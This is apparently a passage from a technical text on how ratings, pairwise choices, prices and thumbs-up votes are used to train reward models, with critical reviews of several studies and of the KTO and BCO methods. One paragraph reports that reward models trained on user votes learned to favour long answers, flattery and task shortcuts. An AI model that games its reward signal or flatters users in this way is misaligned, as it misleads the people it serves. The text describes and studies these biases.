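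Developers still collect ratings because a rating records how good an annotator judges a response to be, and if annotators use the scale in the same way, ratings can be compared across prompts. An annotator who gives the warm but wrong answer about blood-pressure tablets a 2 marks it as poor, whatever the alternatives were.

### What the level is good for

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both ratings and choices. They coded their annotators' five-point ratings as 0 to 4, and a rating-trained model's scores mostly stay within that range, so a 3 still means a mostly helpful response. They trained their best model first on ratings and then on choices, and its scores for the responses in RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. They therefore recommend rating-trained models for filtering training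 data, where a developer may want to keep every response above a fixed quality, including several for one prompt and none for another.

Ratings are also cheaper when there are many responses per prompt. Rating five responses takes five labels, but comparing every pair takes ten. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five responses to each of about 5,200 prompts. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 choices. The choices cost more partly because they asked for each one twice, once with the responses in each order.

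In return, ratings demand more of annotators. They have to share a scale and apply it consistently throughout the day and across tasks as different as arithmetic and love poetry. The squared-error loss also requires equal steps between ratings, because it treats the distance from 1 to 2 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5. An annotator who consistently gives dangerous advice a 1 and dull answers a 2 still breaks that assumption.

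People also cluster their ratings at one end of the scale. When Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers rate responses from 1 to 7, about 80% scored above 4, and many got a 7. Two responses that both get a 7 are tied, even if one is much better.

### Correcting for each annotator's habits

Some of these problems have a simple statistical remedy. If annotator $a$ gives ratings that average $m_a$ with a standard deviation of $d_a$, the developer can replace each rating $s$ with

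$$z = \frac{s - m_a}{d_a}$$

which measures how far the rating lies above or below that annotator's own average. Suppose a lenient annotator averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a strict one averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A 4 from the lenient annotator becomes −1 and a 4 from the strict one becomes +1. The same number was mild criticism from one person and praise from the other.

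Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much normalisation helps. Sixteen university students rated 800 German-to-English machine translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and another 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with a "no preference" option. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle any number of raters. Alpha was 0.23 for the raw ratings and 0.24 for the choices, so neither format had an advantage. Normalisation raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28, a statistically significant improvement.

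That is a useful gain for a correction that needs no extra labelling, but agreement remained low. Normalisation removes only differences in how lenient annotators are and how widely they spread their scores. It can't correct for an annotator who is strict about grammar in the morning but not in the afternoon, or for two annotators who rank the same translations differently.

Normalising each annotator's ratings can also remove real information, because it is only fair if every annotator saw an equally good batch of responses. If one of them rated mostly answers to hard medical questions, on which the model did badly, their low average reflects the responses, and subtracting it makes poor answers look ordinary. Assigning responses to annotators at random prevents this, but normalised scores still lose the written meaning of the levels. Zero now means "about average for this annotator", which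 is enough for ranking responses but not for judging whether the average response was fit to publish.

Kreutzer and colleagues also repeated some items to see whether each person answered consistently. Alpha for self-agreement averaged 0.51 for choices and 0.40 for ratings, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance with so few participants. The students found choosing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who rated said weighing different kinds of error was hard, while those who chose struggled with pairs that were similar or similarly bad.

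Ratings had the higher alpha when Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the most self-consistent people. The eight remaining raters, out of 16, had an alpha of 0.51, and the five remaining choosers, out of 14, had an alpha of 0.39. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later gave these two figures as evidence that ratings are the more reliable format. The evidence is weak, because the two groups had different cut-offs and one group had only five people. When Kreutzer and colleagues instead kept everyone and dropped the translations that caused the most disagreement, choices had the slightly higher alpha, 0.35 against 0.32. It seems safer to say that normalised ratings can be about as reliable as choices, which is still surprising because people often assume that comparing is much more reliable.

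### How often ratings and choices disagree

Two formats can be equally reliable and still favour different responses. To measure how often this happens, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and recruited 26 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis pooled three of the four judgements. Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into choices by checking which response in each pair had the higher rating.

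The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency problem that affects about 60% of comparisons. Their full results, as percentages of all pairs, look less dramatic:

| | Choosers preferred A | Choosers preferred B | Choosers called them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A had the higher rating | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| B had the higher rating | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
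| The ratings were equal | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 |

The ratings favoured one response and the choosers the other in only 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response in about 66% of cases.

The agreement is still low. Given how often each format produced each result, 33% of the pairs would have matched by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11. Even among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, kappa is about 0.32, because 50% would have matched by chance.

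Ties have different causes in the two formats. A chooser who clicks "equal" has compared the responses and found no difference worth naming. Two responses can get the same rating without anyone judging them equal, because one that deserves 5.6 and one that deserves 6.4 both get a 6. This rounding probably accounts for many of the 27.5% of pairs in which the ratings tied but the choosers had a preference. A developer who cares about these small differences should ask for a choice or use a finer scale.

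The outright reversals are harder to interpret, because the two groups were different people. Random error alone could explain the 66% agreement. If raters using each format independently picked the better response 78% of the time, the two formats would agree in $0.78^2 + 0.22^2$, or 66%, of cases. The two responses in a pair may also have gone to different raters, in which case one lenient rater could reverse the order.

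Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people by comparing one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1%, so changing both the format and the people caused about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The format may still account for part of the disagreement, because pooled labels from three people on each side should agree better than one person does with a majority.

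In another check, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators both responses side by side but had them rate each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing one. The order of these ratings disagreed with the order of the single-response ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as the choices did, so the disagreement doesn't depend on asking for a choice. Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together, but noise between annotators alone could produce the same figure. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to measure how well two rounds of single-response ratings agree.

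Ratings and choices also disagree when a single AI model gives both, and differences between people can't explain that. GPT-3.5, with its randomness setting at zero, provided both ratings and choices on 42,000 pairs, and the two matched in 42% of them. Kappa is about 0.06, lower than for the crowdworkers. For GPT-4, a stronger model, the two matched in 50%. These models are from 2023, but the results show that changing the format can alter a single judge's answers. GPT-3.5 also produced far more ties than people did, partly because Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped with the order of the responses.

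In a few cases, the human annotators' explanations suggested that raters and choosers had judged by different standards. In one, the choosers preferred a dense response to a dull one, while the raters marked the dense response down for its density and for not following the instructions. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* describes the opposite pattern, in which raters reward density and choosers prefer accuracy. Both patterns may well have occurred in particular cases, but a developer can't use them to predict which qualities each format favours.

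When ratings and choices disagreed, the two responses also tended to have closer ratings than when they agreed. So the feedback format matters least for the clear cases that reward models already handle well.

### Which format trains the better model

A developer could accept the disagreement if one format reliably produced better models. Kreutzer and colleagues found that ratings did. They trained one reward model by regression on the normalised ratings and another on the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, then compared each model's scores for new translations with the number of edits each translation needed to match a human one. A good reward model gives low scores to translations that need many edits, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on choices. Reinforcement learning raised the translation system's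 score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the choices model.

Kreutzer and colleagues link these results to the reliability of the ratings, but their own control experiment suggests another cause. They repeated the training with artificial labels, calculated by a formula based on overlap with human translations. These labels contain no human error, yet the gap between the formats widened from −0.13 to −0.26. Ratings must therefore have had some other advantage, probably that 800 separate numbers contain more information than 400 choices, which matters greatly when the dataset is tiny. The models trained on choices also seem to have overfitted. A modern reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about good writing, so it may need the extra information less.

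Bansal and colleagues got a different result with larger datasets. They had too few human labels to train reward models, so they used GPT-3.5's ratings and choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new prompts. People compared the picks with responses by an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, either by choosing between the two or by rating each from 1 to 7. Without a reward model, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the comparisons judged by choice, with ties counting as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate under each way of judging.

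| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours models trained on it, but their evidence is stronger for choices than for ratings. When people chose, the choice-trained model led by 5.9 points. When they rated, the rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points. That lead is far too small to be meaningful, because with 553 prompts a single win rate can be off by about 4 points in either direction. The table does support a narrower claim, that a clear winner under one way of judging can be level with its rival under the other. GPT-3.5's judgments showed a similar pattern.

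The training data may also have given choices an unfair advantage. GPT-3.5 made every choice twice, and pairs on which it contradicted itself were dropped before training. Nobody checked the ratings this way, so cleaner labels may explain some of the choice-trained model's lead. And since all the labels came from one AI model, the experiment can't show which format gets more useful labels from human annotators.

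### Both formats from the same annotators

HelpSteer2-Preference removes some of these confounds. Wang and colleagues had the same people rate both responses and then compare them, using the seven options described earlier. They used only human labels and trained every reward model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The two kinds of label matched far better here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The correlation between strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness rating was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases. The use of different people explains part of the contrast, and so does the order of the task. An annotator who has just given A a 2 and B a 4 is unlikely to then choose A. Some of the agreement therefore reflects a wish to be consistent, and ratings and choices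 would probably have matched less well if they had been collected in separate sessions.

Even so, the choices added information, because the annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. That fits the rounding explanation for the crowdworkers' ties, since an annotator can think that two responses both deserve a 3 and still know which one they would rather have. Earlier survey research found similar differences. Wang and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick, which found that rankings and ratings of people's values agreed overall but captured different aspects of those values. John McCarty and L. J. Shrum found in 2000 that forced choices separated people's preferences more finely than ratings did.

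Annotators also seemed to agree more on choices than on helpfulness ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.878 against 0.791, but the kappa for choices was 0.489 before filtering.

The reward models' RewardBench scores were close:

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

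Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Their scores support this. Training on choices worked nearly as well as training on ratings when the loss accounted for the strength of each preference. Training on choices without their strength did worse, even though the annotators and responses were the same.

The evidence for combining the formats is a smaller difference, 0.7 points over ratings alone. In a good control, Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used those instead of the real choices in the second stage of training. The score was 92.9, no better than before, so the improvement came from the annotators' extra judgements and not from the pairwise loss. Training on choices first and ratings second gave only 92.2, perhaps because training on choices produces scores from about −35 to 5, which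 are a poor starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

This result depends heavily on filtering. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, the combined score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar ones, it fell to 92.3. Both figures are below the 93.0 for ratings alone. Adding choices therefore helped only after the annotators' disagreements were filtered out, which a project that can afford just one label per pair cannot do.

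The benchmark also limits how precisely the models can be compared. RewardBench contains 2,985 tasks, so a score of 93 would have a standard error of about half a point if every task counted equally. Some tasks count for more than others, which makes the score noisier. Wang and colleagues considered the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported the one that did best on RewardBench, which inflates every score in the table. They later learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped with the benchmark, and removing these lowered the combined score to 93.3. They consider that change minor, and it is, but it is more than half of the gain from combining the formats. The 1.5-point gap between bare choices and ratings is more reliable, but the order of the other models is uncertain.

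RewardBench also tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order. Training on choices teaches this directly, so it is a good result for ratings that they performed about as well. The main reason to collect ratings is to get scores with a stable meaning, which this kind of benchmark does not measure.

Wang and colleagues found larger differences when they skipped the reward model and trained a language model directly on pairs with DPO. On Arena Hard, where GPT-4 compares responses to difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, the model trained on real choices scored 52.8 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 47.7. On AlpacaEval, which also uses comparisons, the scores were 40.4 and 32.6. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10, they were nearly equal, at 8.66 and 8.61. As in Bansal and colleagues' results, training on choices seems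 to give an advantage only when the judge compares responses, though three benchmarks are too few to establish this. Still, a developer who trains on choices should expect a more favourable result from testing by comparison than from testing by ratings.

### The argument that choices cannot settle trade-offs

Choices between responses indicate which one is better for a given prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that a developer also needs to know how much better it is, and that no number of choices can provide this. They distinguish ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, from cardinal feedback, which also measures the size of each difference on a scale where sizes can be added.

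Whitfill and Slocum start from the fact that a developer ends up with one model for all prompts, so training that improves some responses will often make others worse. They followed 100 test examples through a DPO run and found that the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had traded some prompts off against others without any information about which mattered more.

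The next premise is that the developer has coherent preferences between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer can compare any two models, that these preferences are transitive, that they don't jump abruptly when a model changes slightly, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't reverse the preference between them. A standard theorem of decision theory then shows that the developer ranks models as if by adding up a value for each response:

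$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the value of that response to the developer.

Suppose only two models are available. The first gives better medical advice and the second writes better birthday messages. A health service and a greeting-card company each want to choose one. They agree on which medical answer and which birthday message is better, so their annotators would record the same choices. A training method that uses only those choices has to return the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the two datasets stay identical. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no method using ordinal feedback alone can find the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

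The proof is sound. One objection is that reward models do produce sizes for preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model infers from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum answer that this frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone will choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so both pairs would get the same large score gap. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, which isn't enough to show how often people prefer each response.

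They also make a statistical objection, which is less convincing. They asked people to put a value on the differences between responses, and the values were more tightly bunched than the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model would suggest. But that curve describes the random error when people judge a single pair, not how the differences are distributed across thousands of pairs, so the mismatch doesn't count against it.

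#### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If $w$ is the price of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$L = \left(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\right)^2$$

Money has a natural scale on which $5 is worth five times as much as $1, if each extra dollar matters equally to the annotator. Annotators differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by the standard deviation of that person's prices, much as Kreutzer and colleagues did with ratings. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and annotators reported that naming a price took 6 to 10% longer than choosing.

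This is not an argument for ratings from 1 to 5, which cover too narrow a range of improvements. Whitfill and Slocum reject such scales because a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1, but their own framework does not depend on that ratio. They prove that adding a different constant to the values for each prompt leaves the ranking of models unchanged, since every model answers every prompt. The ranking therefore depends on the size of one improvement relative to another and not on the level of a response, even though recording that level is the main attraction of a rating. A five-point scale can express only improvements of one to four steps. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a dangerous medical error is worth 100 and a stylistic improvement 0.2. Neither a five-point rating nor a weight of 1 to 3 on a choice can represent that ratio of 500 to 1.

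The theorem as stated still doesn't apply to a strength scale, because it covers only data that record which response is better. "Much better" is a rough measure of size, especially if the guidelines tie it to importance. Wang and colleagues did this in part by telling annotators to use that label when one response was correct and the other wasn't. Their 1.2-point gain from weighting choices is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's claim that size matters, although RewardBench doesn't test trade-offs between prompts.

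The theorem also covers the worst case, and gives little indication of how often ordinal training goes wrong in practice. Whitfill and Slocum measured this in a small experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose between the responses, priced the differences and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on choices was usually enough, selecting the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, while training on prices did so in 90.3%. The two methods selected different models in 48 cases, where prices were right 91.7% of the time and choices 33.3%. Training on choices selected the wrong model in about 67 cases, and training on prices made the same mistake in roughly half of them. The experiment favours prices somewhat, because the same person supplied both the prices and the overall preference.

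Another objection is that the prices reflect the annotators' preferences, while the theorem is about the developer's. Whitfill and Slocum say explicitly that they are not trying to combine the preferences of many people. The annotators were also naming sums they never had to pay, for responses to questions they had not asked. Somebody without high blood pressure may put a low price on a correct answer about blood pressure tablets. A developer who knows that medical accuracy matters more than birthday messages could instead give medical prompts a higher weight in training, without collecting any prices. This would cost less, but it would only account for differences between topics, not the difference between a trivial and a dangerous mistake on the same topic.

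Annotators may also be unable to price responses accurately. Whitfill and Slocum report that a model trained on prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the prices contain a learnable signal, but the comparison is unfair because the model trained on choices had no price data from which to learn the scale.

Whitfill and Slocum got their most impressive result with simulated annotators. A language model trained on exact differences in value reached an average value 50% higher than one trained on choices, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other after 14,000. But the labels contained no errors, and the scoring model that produced them also scored the results, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what human annotators would achieve.

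The gains were smaller with real prices. The language model trained on prices favoured the response that people preferred 51.6% of the time, and the one trained on choices did so 51.1% of the time. When each pair was weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The price-trained model did better on pairs that an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, considered substantively different (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which is the trade-off the method is designed to make. On Arena Hard, the price-trained model won 5.9% of its comparisons and the choice-trained model won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is about two percentage points, and both models lost nearly every comparison.

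## Thumbs up and thumbs down as a training label

Rating a response with a thumbs up or down takes much less effort than naming a price or picking a number from 1 to 5, so a chatbot can offer the option after every answer. Lambert describes this as one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models already in use. Some products add other one-tap reactions, such as the Love reaction on Meta's assistant, which *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares with thumbs up and thumbs down. Each interface records a binary vote on one response, usually from the person who asked the question.

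A binary vote is a rating with two levels and no guidelines about where one ends and the other begins. Users press thumbs up when a response is good enough for them, and how good that is depends on the person and on the question. Someone may accept a feeble joke for a birthday card but want a medical answer to be exactly right. Write $t$ for this threshold and $q$ for the quality of the response, on the same scale. A simple model of the vote is then

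$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma(q - t)$$

Suppose a strict user with a threshold of 2 sees a response of quality 1.5. The chance of a thumbs up is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%. If a lenient user with a threshold of 0 sees a response of quality 0.5, the chance is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. Ranking the two responses by their chance of a thumbs up would put the worse one first.

If both users had voted on both responses, the better one would have averaged 60% and the worse one 40%. Differences between users therefore cancel out when responses are assigned to users at random and there are enough votes. In a real product, the strict users may be the experts who ask the hardest questions, so their thresholds are correlated with the responses they see. A pairwise choice avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses, so their threshold cancels out. A developer could also adjust for each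 user's voting habits, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with ratings, but only for users who vote often enough for those habits to be estimated.

### Who votes and who stays silent

Most users don't vote. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. The other users may have been pleased, bored, mildly annoyed or unaware of the button. Unlike a tie between two responses, which somebody chose, a missing vote isn't an answer, so recording it as neutral would invent a label.

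Recording missing feedback as negative would be worse. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about actions such as copying a response, which a satisfied user may have no reason to do. Users' follow-up messages help only a little. *WildReward* (2026) had an AI model classify 10,000 of them from real conversations. About 82% expressed no feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Some of the negative messages were also poor labels, such as complaints about a model that had correctly refused a request.

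An annotator has to judge every response in the queue, while users decide for themselves whether to vote, and that decision often depends on how they feel about the response. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show why the votes alone can't reveal how many users were satisfied. An invented example with 10,000 conversations illustrates the problem:

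| | If 80% of users are satisfied | If 40% of users are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000, of whom 1% vote | 4,000, of whom 2% vote |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000, of whom 5% vote | 6,000, of whom 1.7% vote |
| Votes recorded | 80 up, 100 down | 80 up, 100 down |

The developer sees the same 180 votes, 44% of them positive, in both cases, and more votes in the same proportions would not help tell the cases apart. Weighting each topic by its share of the traffic corrects for topics that attract unusually many votes, but not for dissatisfied users voting more readily than satisfied ones within every topic.

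Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add rough assumptions about the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4's scores for AI responses, by treating those scores as the truth and simulating which users would vote. The share of positive votes missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method missed it by 4 to 13 points with the added assumptions, and by 22 to 33 points with only weak assumptions. It seems doubtful that an operator can get the facts needed for the added assumptions from the votes themselves, as they suggest, because the operator sees how many thumbs up arrived but not how many users were satisfied. In the table, the operator can't tell a voting rate of 1% from one of 2%.

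A reward model can tolerate some of this bias, because it mainly has to rank responses. If dissatisfied users are $k$ times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, and everyone who votes does so honestly, the chance that a recorded vote is positive becomes

$$P(\text{thumbs up} \mid \text{the user voted}) = \sigma(q - t - \log k)$$

With $k=5$, as in the first column of the table, the effect is the same as raising everyone's threshold by 1.6. If $k$ is the same everywhere, all the scores fall by 1.6 and stay in the same order, but the order becomes less accurate when $k$ varies with the kind of response.

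*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training conversational models in production, describes several ways in which votes can mislead a reward model. Users often skipped the vote when the model asked a clarifying question and voted on the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs up favoured long answers over questions. In the blood-pressure example, a chatbot that first asked what the prescriber had said might get no vote. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, which rewards flattery. The ratio of positive to negative votes also differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict votes by recognising the task without assessing the response.

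### A classifier, with or without a reward model

The simplest way to train on votes is to fit the reward model as a classifier with the cross-entropy loss. Its score can then serve as a reward, which will reflect the users' thresholds for giving a thumbs up.

Other methods train the language model directly, as DPO does with pairs. They use the change in the language model's own probabilities as the score:

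$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response's score is positive if the model has become more likely to write it and negative if the model has become less likely to. DPO widens the gap between the scores of a chosen and a rejected response. A thumbs up or thumbs down rates only one response, so the training method has to supply a reference point in place of the second.

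### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their reference point from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, become less sensitive as the gain or loss grows, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original value curve, which was numerically unstable in training, with a sigmoid. For a reference point $z_0$, the losses are

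$$L_{\text{up}} = \lambda_{\text{up}}\left[1 - \sigma(r - z_0)\right], \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \lambda_{\text{down}}\left[1 - \sigma(z_0 - r)\right]$$

Training raises the score of a response with a thumbs up above the reference point and lowers the score of one with a thumbs down below it. The reference point is the average score of the responses the model would now write, which measures how much the model has changed since training began. Calculating it exactly would require generating many new responses at each step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They match each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the scores of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. The mismatch avoids pairing a prompt with a response that is in the data because it was unusually good or bad for that prompt.

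The reference point forces the model to learn what distinguishes approved responses from similar ones. If the model raises the probability of every response that looks vaguely like the approved ones, the average score rises too, and the approved responses gain nothing. Removing the reference point lowered benchmark performance by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

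KTO is based on prospect theory, in which each person judges outcomes against their own reference point. KTO instead calculates one reference point from the language model and uses it for the whole batch, so it doesn't separate strict users from lenient ones.

The weights $\lambda$ compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving thumbs up between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of thumbs down. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up would count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs down. They suggest giving thumbs down the greater total weight when avoiding bad responses matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

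KTO and a classifier also differ in which votes influence them most. A vote's push is how fast the loss falls as the score moves in the right direction. For a thumbs up with a weight of 1, the push is $\sigma(z_0 - r)$ for a classifier with the same reference point and $\sigma(r - z_0)\,\sigma(z_0 - r)$ for KTO.

| Score relative to the reference point | Push from the classifier | Push from KTO |
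|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When a response with a thumbs up has a score far below the reference point, the classifier makes a large update to raise the score, while KTO nearly ignores the vote. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since votes that contradict the model so sharply are often mistakes. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. For example, an expert's thumbs down on a fluent response with a subtle error produces the same pattern as an accidental vote.

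### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, went back to the classifier loss and asked how it relates to DPO. For any chosen and rejected response, they proved that

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) < -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}) - \log\sigma(-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The left side is the DPO loss for the pair, and the right side is the classifier loss when the chosen response counts as a thumbs up and the rejected one as a thumbs down. Reducing the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, but that bound may be far above the DPO loss itself. If the chosen response has a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 3, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier loss is 3.06, because the classifier loss heavily penalizes any positive score for a rejected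 response.

Jung and colleagues fix this by subtracting a reference point $\delta$ from both scores. The inequality still holds, and the two sides are closest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the scores. In the example, subtracting 4 brings the classifier loss down to 0.63. With unpaired votes, they set $\delta$ halfway between the average score of thumbs-up responses and the average score of thumbs-down responses, and update it during training.

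That argument assumes that both responses answer the same prompt. If most thumbs up come from writing tasks and most thumbs down from coding, the model can reduce the loss by learning to tell writing from coding, which is the shortcut that *CharacterFlywheel* describes. The first version of BCO corrected for this with weights. Jung and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, how likely a vote was to be positive, and multiplied the loss for each thumbs down by

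$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)}$$

Suppose thumbs up and thumbs down are equally common, and 80% of thumbs up come from writing tasks and 20% from coding tasks, with the shares reversed for thumbs down. A thumbs down on a writing task then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one on a coding task gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After weighting, thumbs down have the same 80:20 mix as thumbs up, so recognising the topic no longer helps predict the vote.

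The weights balance prompts but not users, so if strict and lenient users ask similar questions, the bias from their different rating thresholds remains. The weights also don't account for users who give no feedback. The 2025 revision of the paper defines BCO using only the classifier loss and the reference point.

### Tests with votes that nobody cast

Most experiments on these methods don't use actual thumbs up or thumbs down votes. In their main comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues used datasets of pairwise choices, counting each chosen response as a thumbs up and each rejected one as a thumbs down. They call this assumption naive. When both responses are excellent, one of them still gets a thumbs down. In these comparisons, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

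They also checked whether KTO was benefiting from the hidden pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the approved responses, so that most rejected ones no longer had a partner, and KTO still did better than DPO. In another test, they used KTO to train a Mistral model on only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model's responses beat a reference response in 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO trained on full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so KTO was not clearly better than DPO, but it did about as well with much less data.

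Jung and colleagues converted ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down labels. In the first version of the BCO paper, they counted a GPT-4 score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. In the revision, they used the human helpfulness ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset and counted only the top rating as a thumbs up.

| Method and data | Source of the "votes" | Result |
|---|---|---|
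| KTO, UltraFeedback | Chosen response up, rejected response down | 53.5 on GSM8K, against 40.0 for DPO |
| KTO, OpenAssistant | The same, with one response per prompt | 63.1% wins, against 60.0% for DPO |
| BCO, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 score of 5 up, lower scores down | 16.2% wins against GPT-3.5, up from 12.2% for a plain classifier |
| BCO, HelpSteer2 | Top human rating up, lower ratings down | More wins than DPO for all four models tested |

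In the third row, the reference point alone raised the win rate to 13.8%, and the prompt weights alone raised it to 14.8%. The fourth result may be partly due to information that DPO wasn't given. If two responses were rated 1 and 3, DPO trained the model towards the response rated 3, while BCO trained it away from both.

The two teams disagree about the best shape for the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's sigmoid with the logarithm that a classifier uses, scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Jung and colleagues used the logarithm with their own reference point and got better results than with KTO. But they kept most training settings the same for every method, and KTO might have done better with different ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that it usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's.

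All these designs remove the selection problem, because every response was labelled by a judge who had to give a label. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded some data at random, whereas whether a real user votes depends on what they thought of the response. Turning ratings into votes also applies a single known cut-off to everyone, and strict and lenient users see the same set of responses. The experiments show that a model can learn well from unpaired yes-or-no labels, which was far from obvious in 2024, but they don't show how well it learns from the votes that users choose to cast.

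### Personalisation from "binary feedback"

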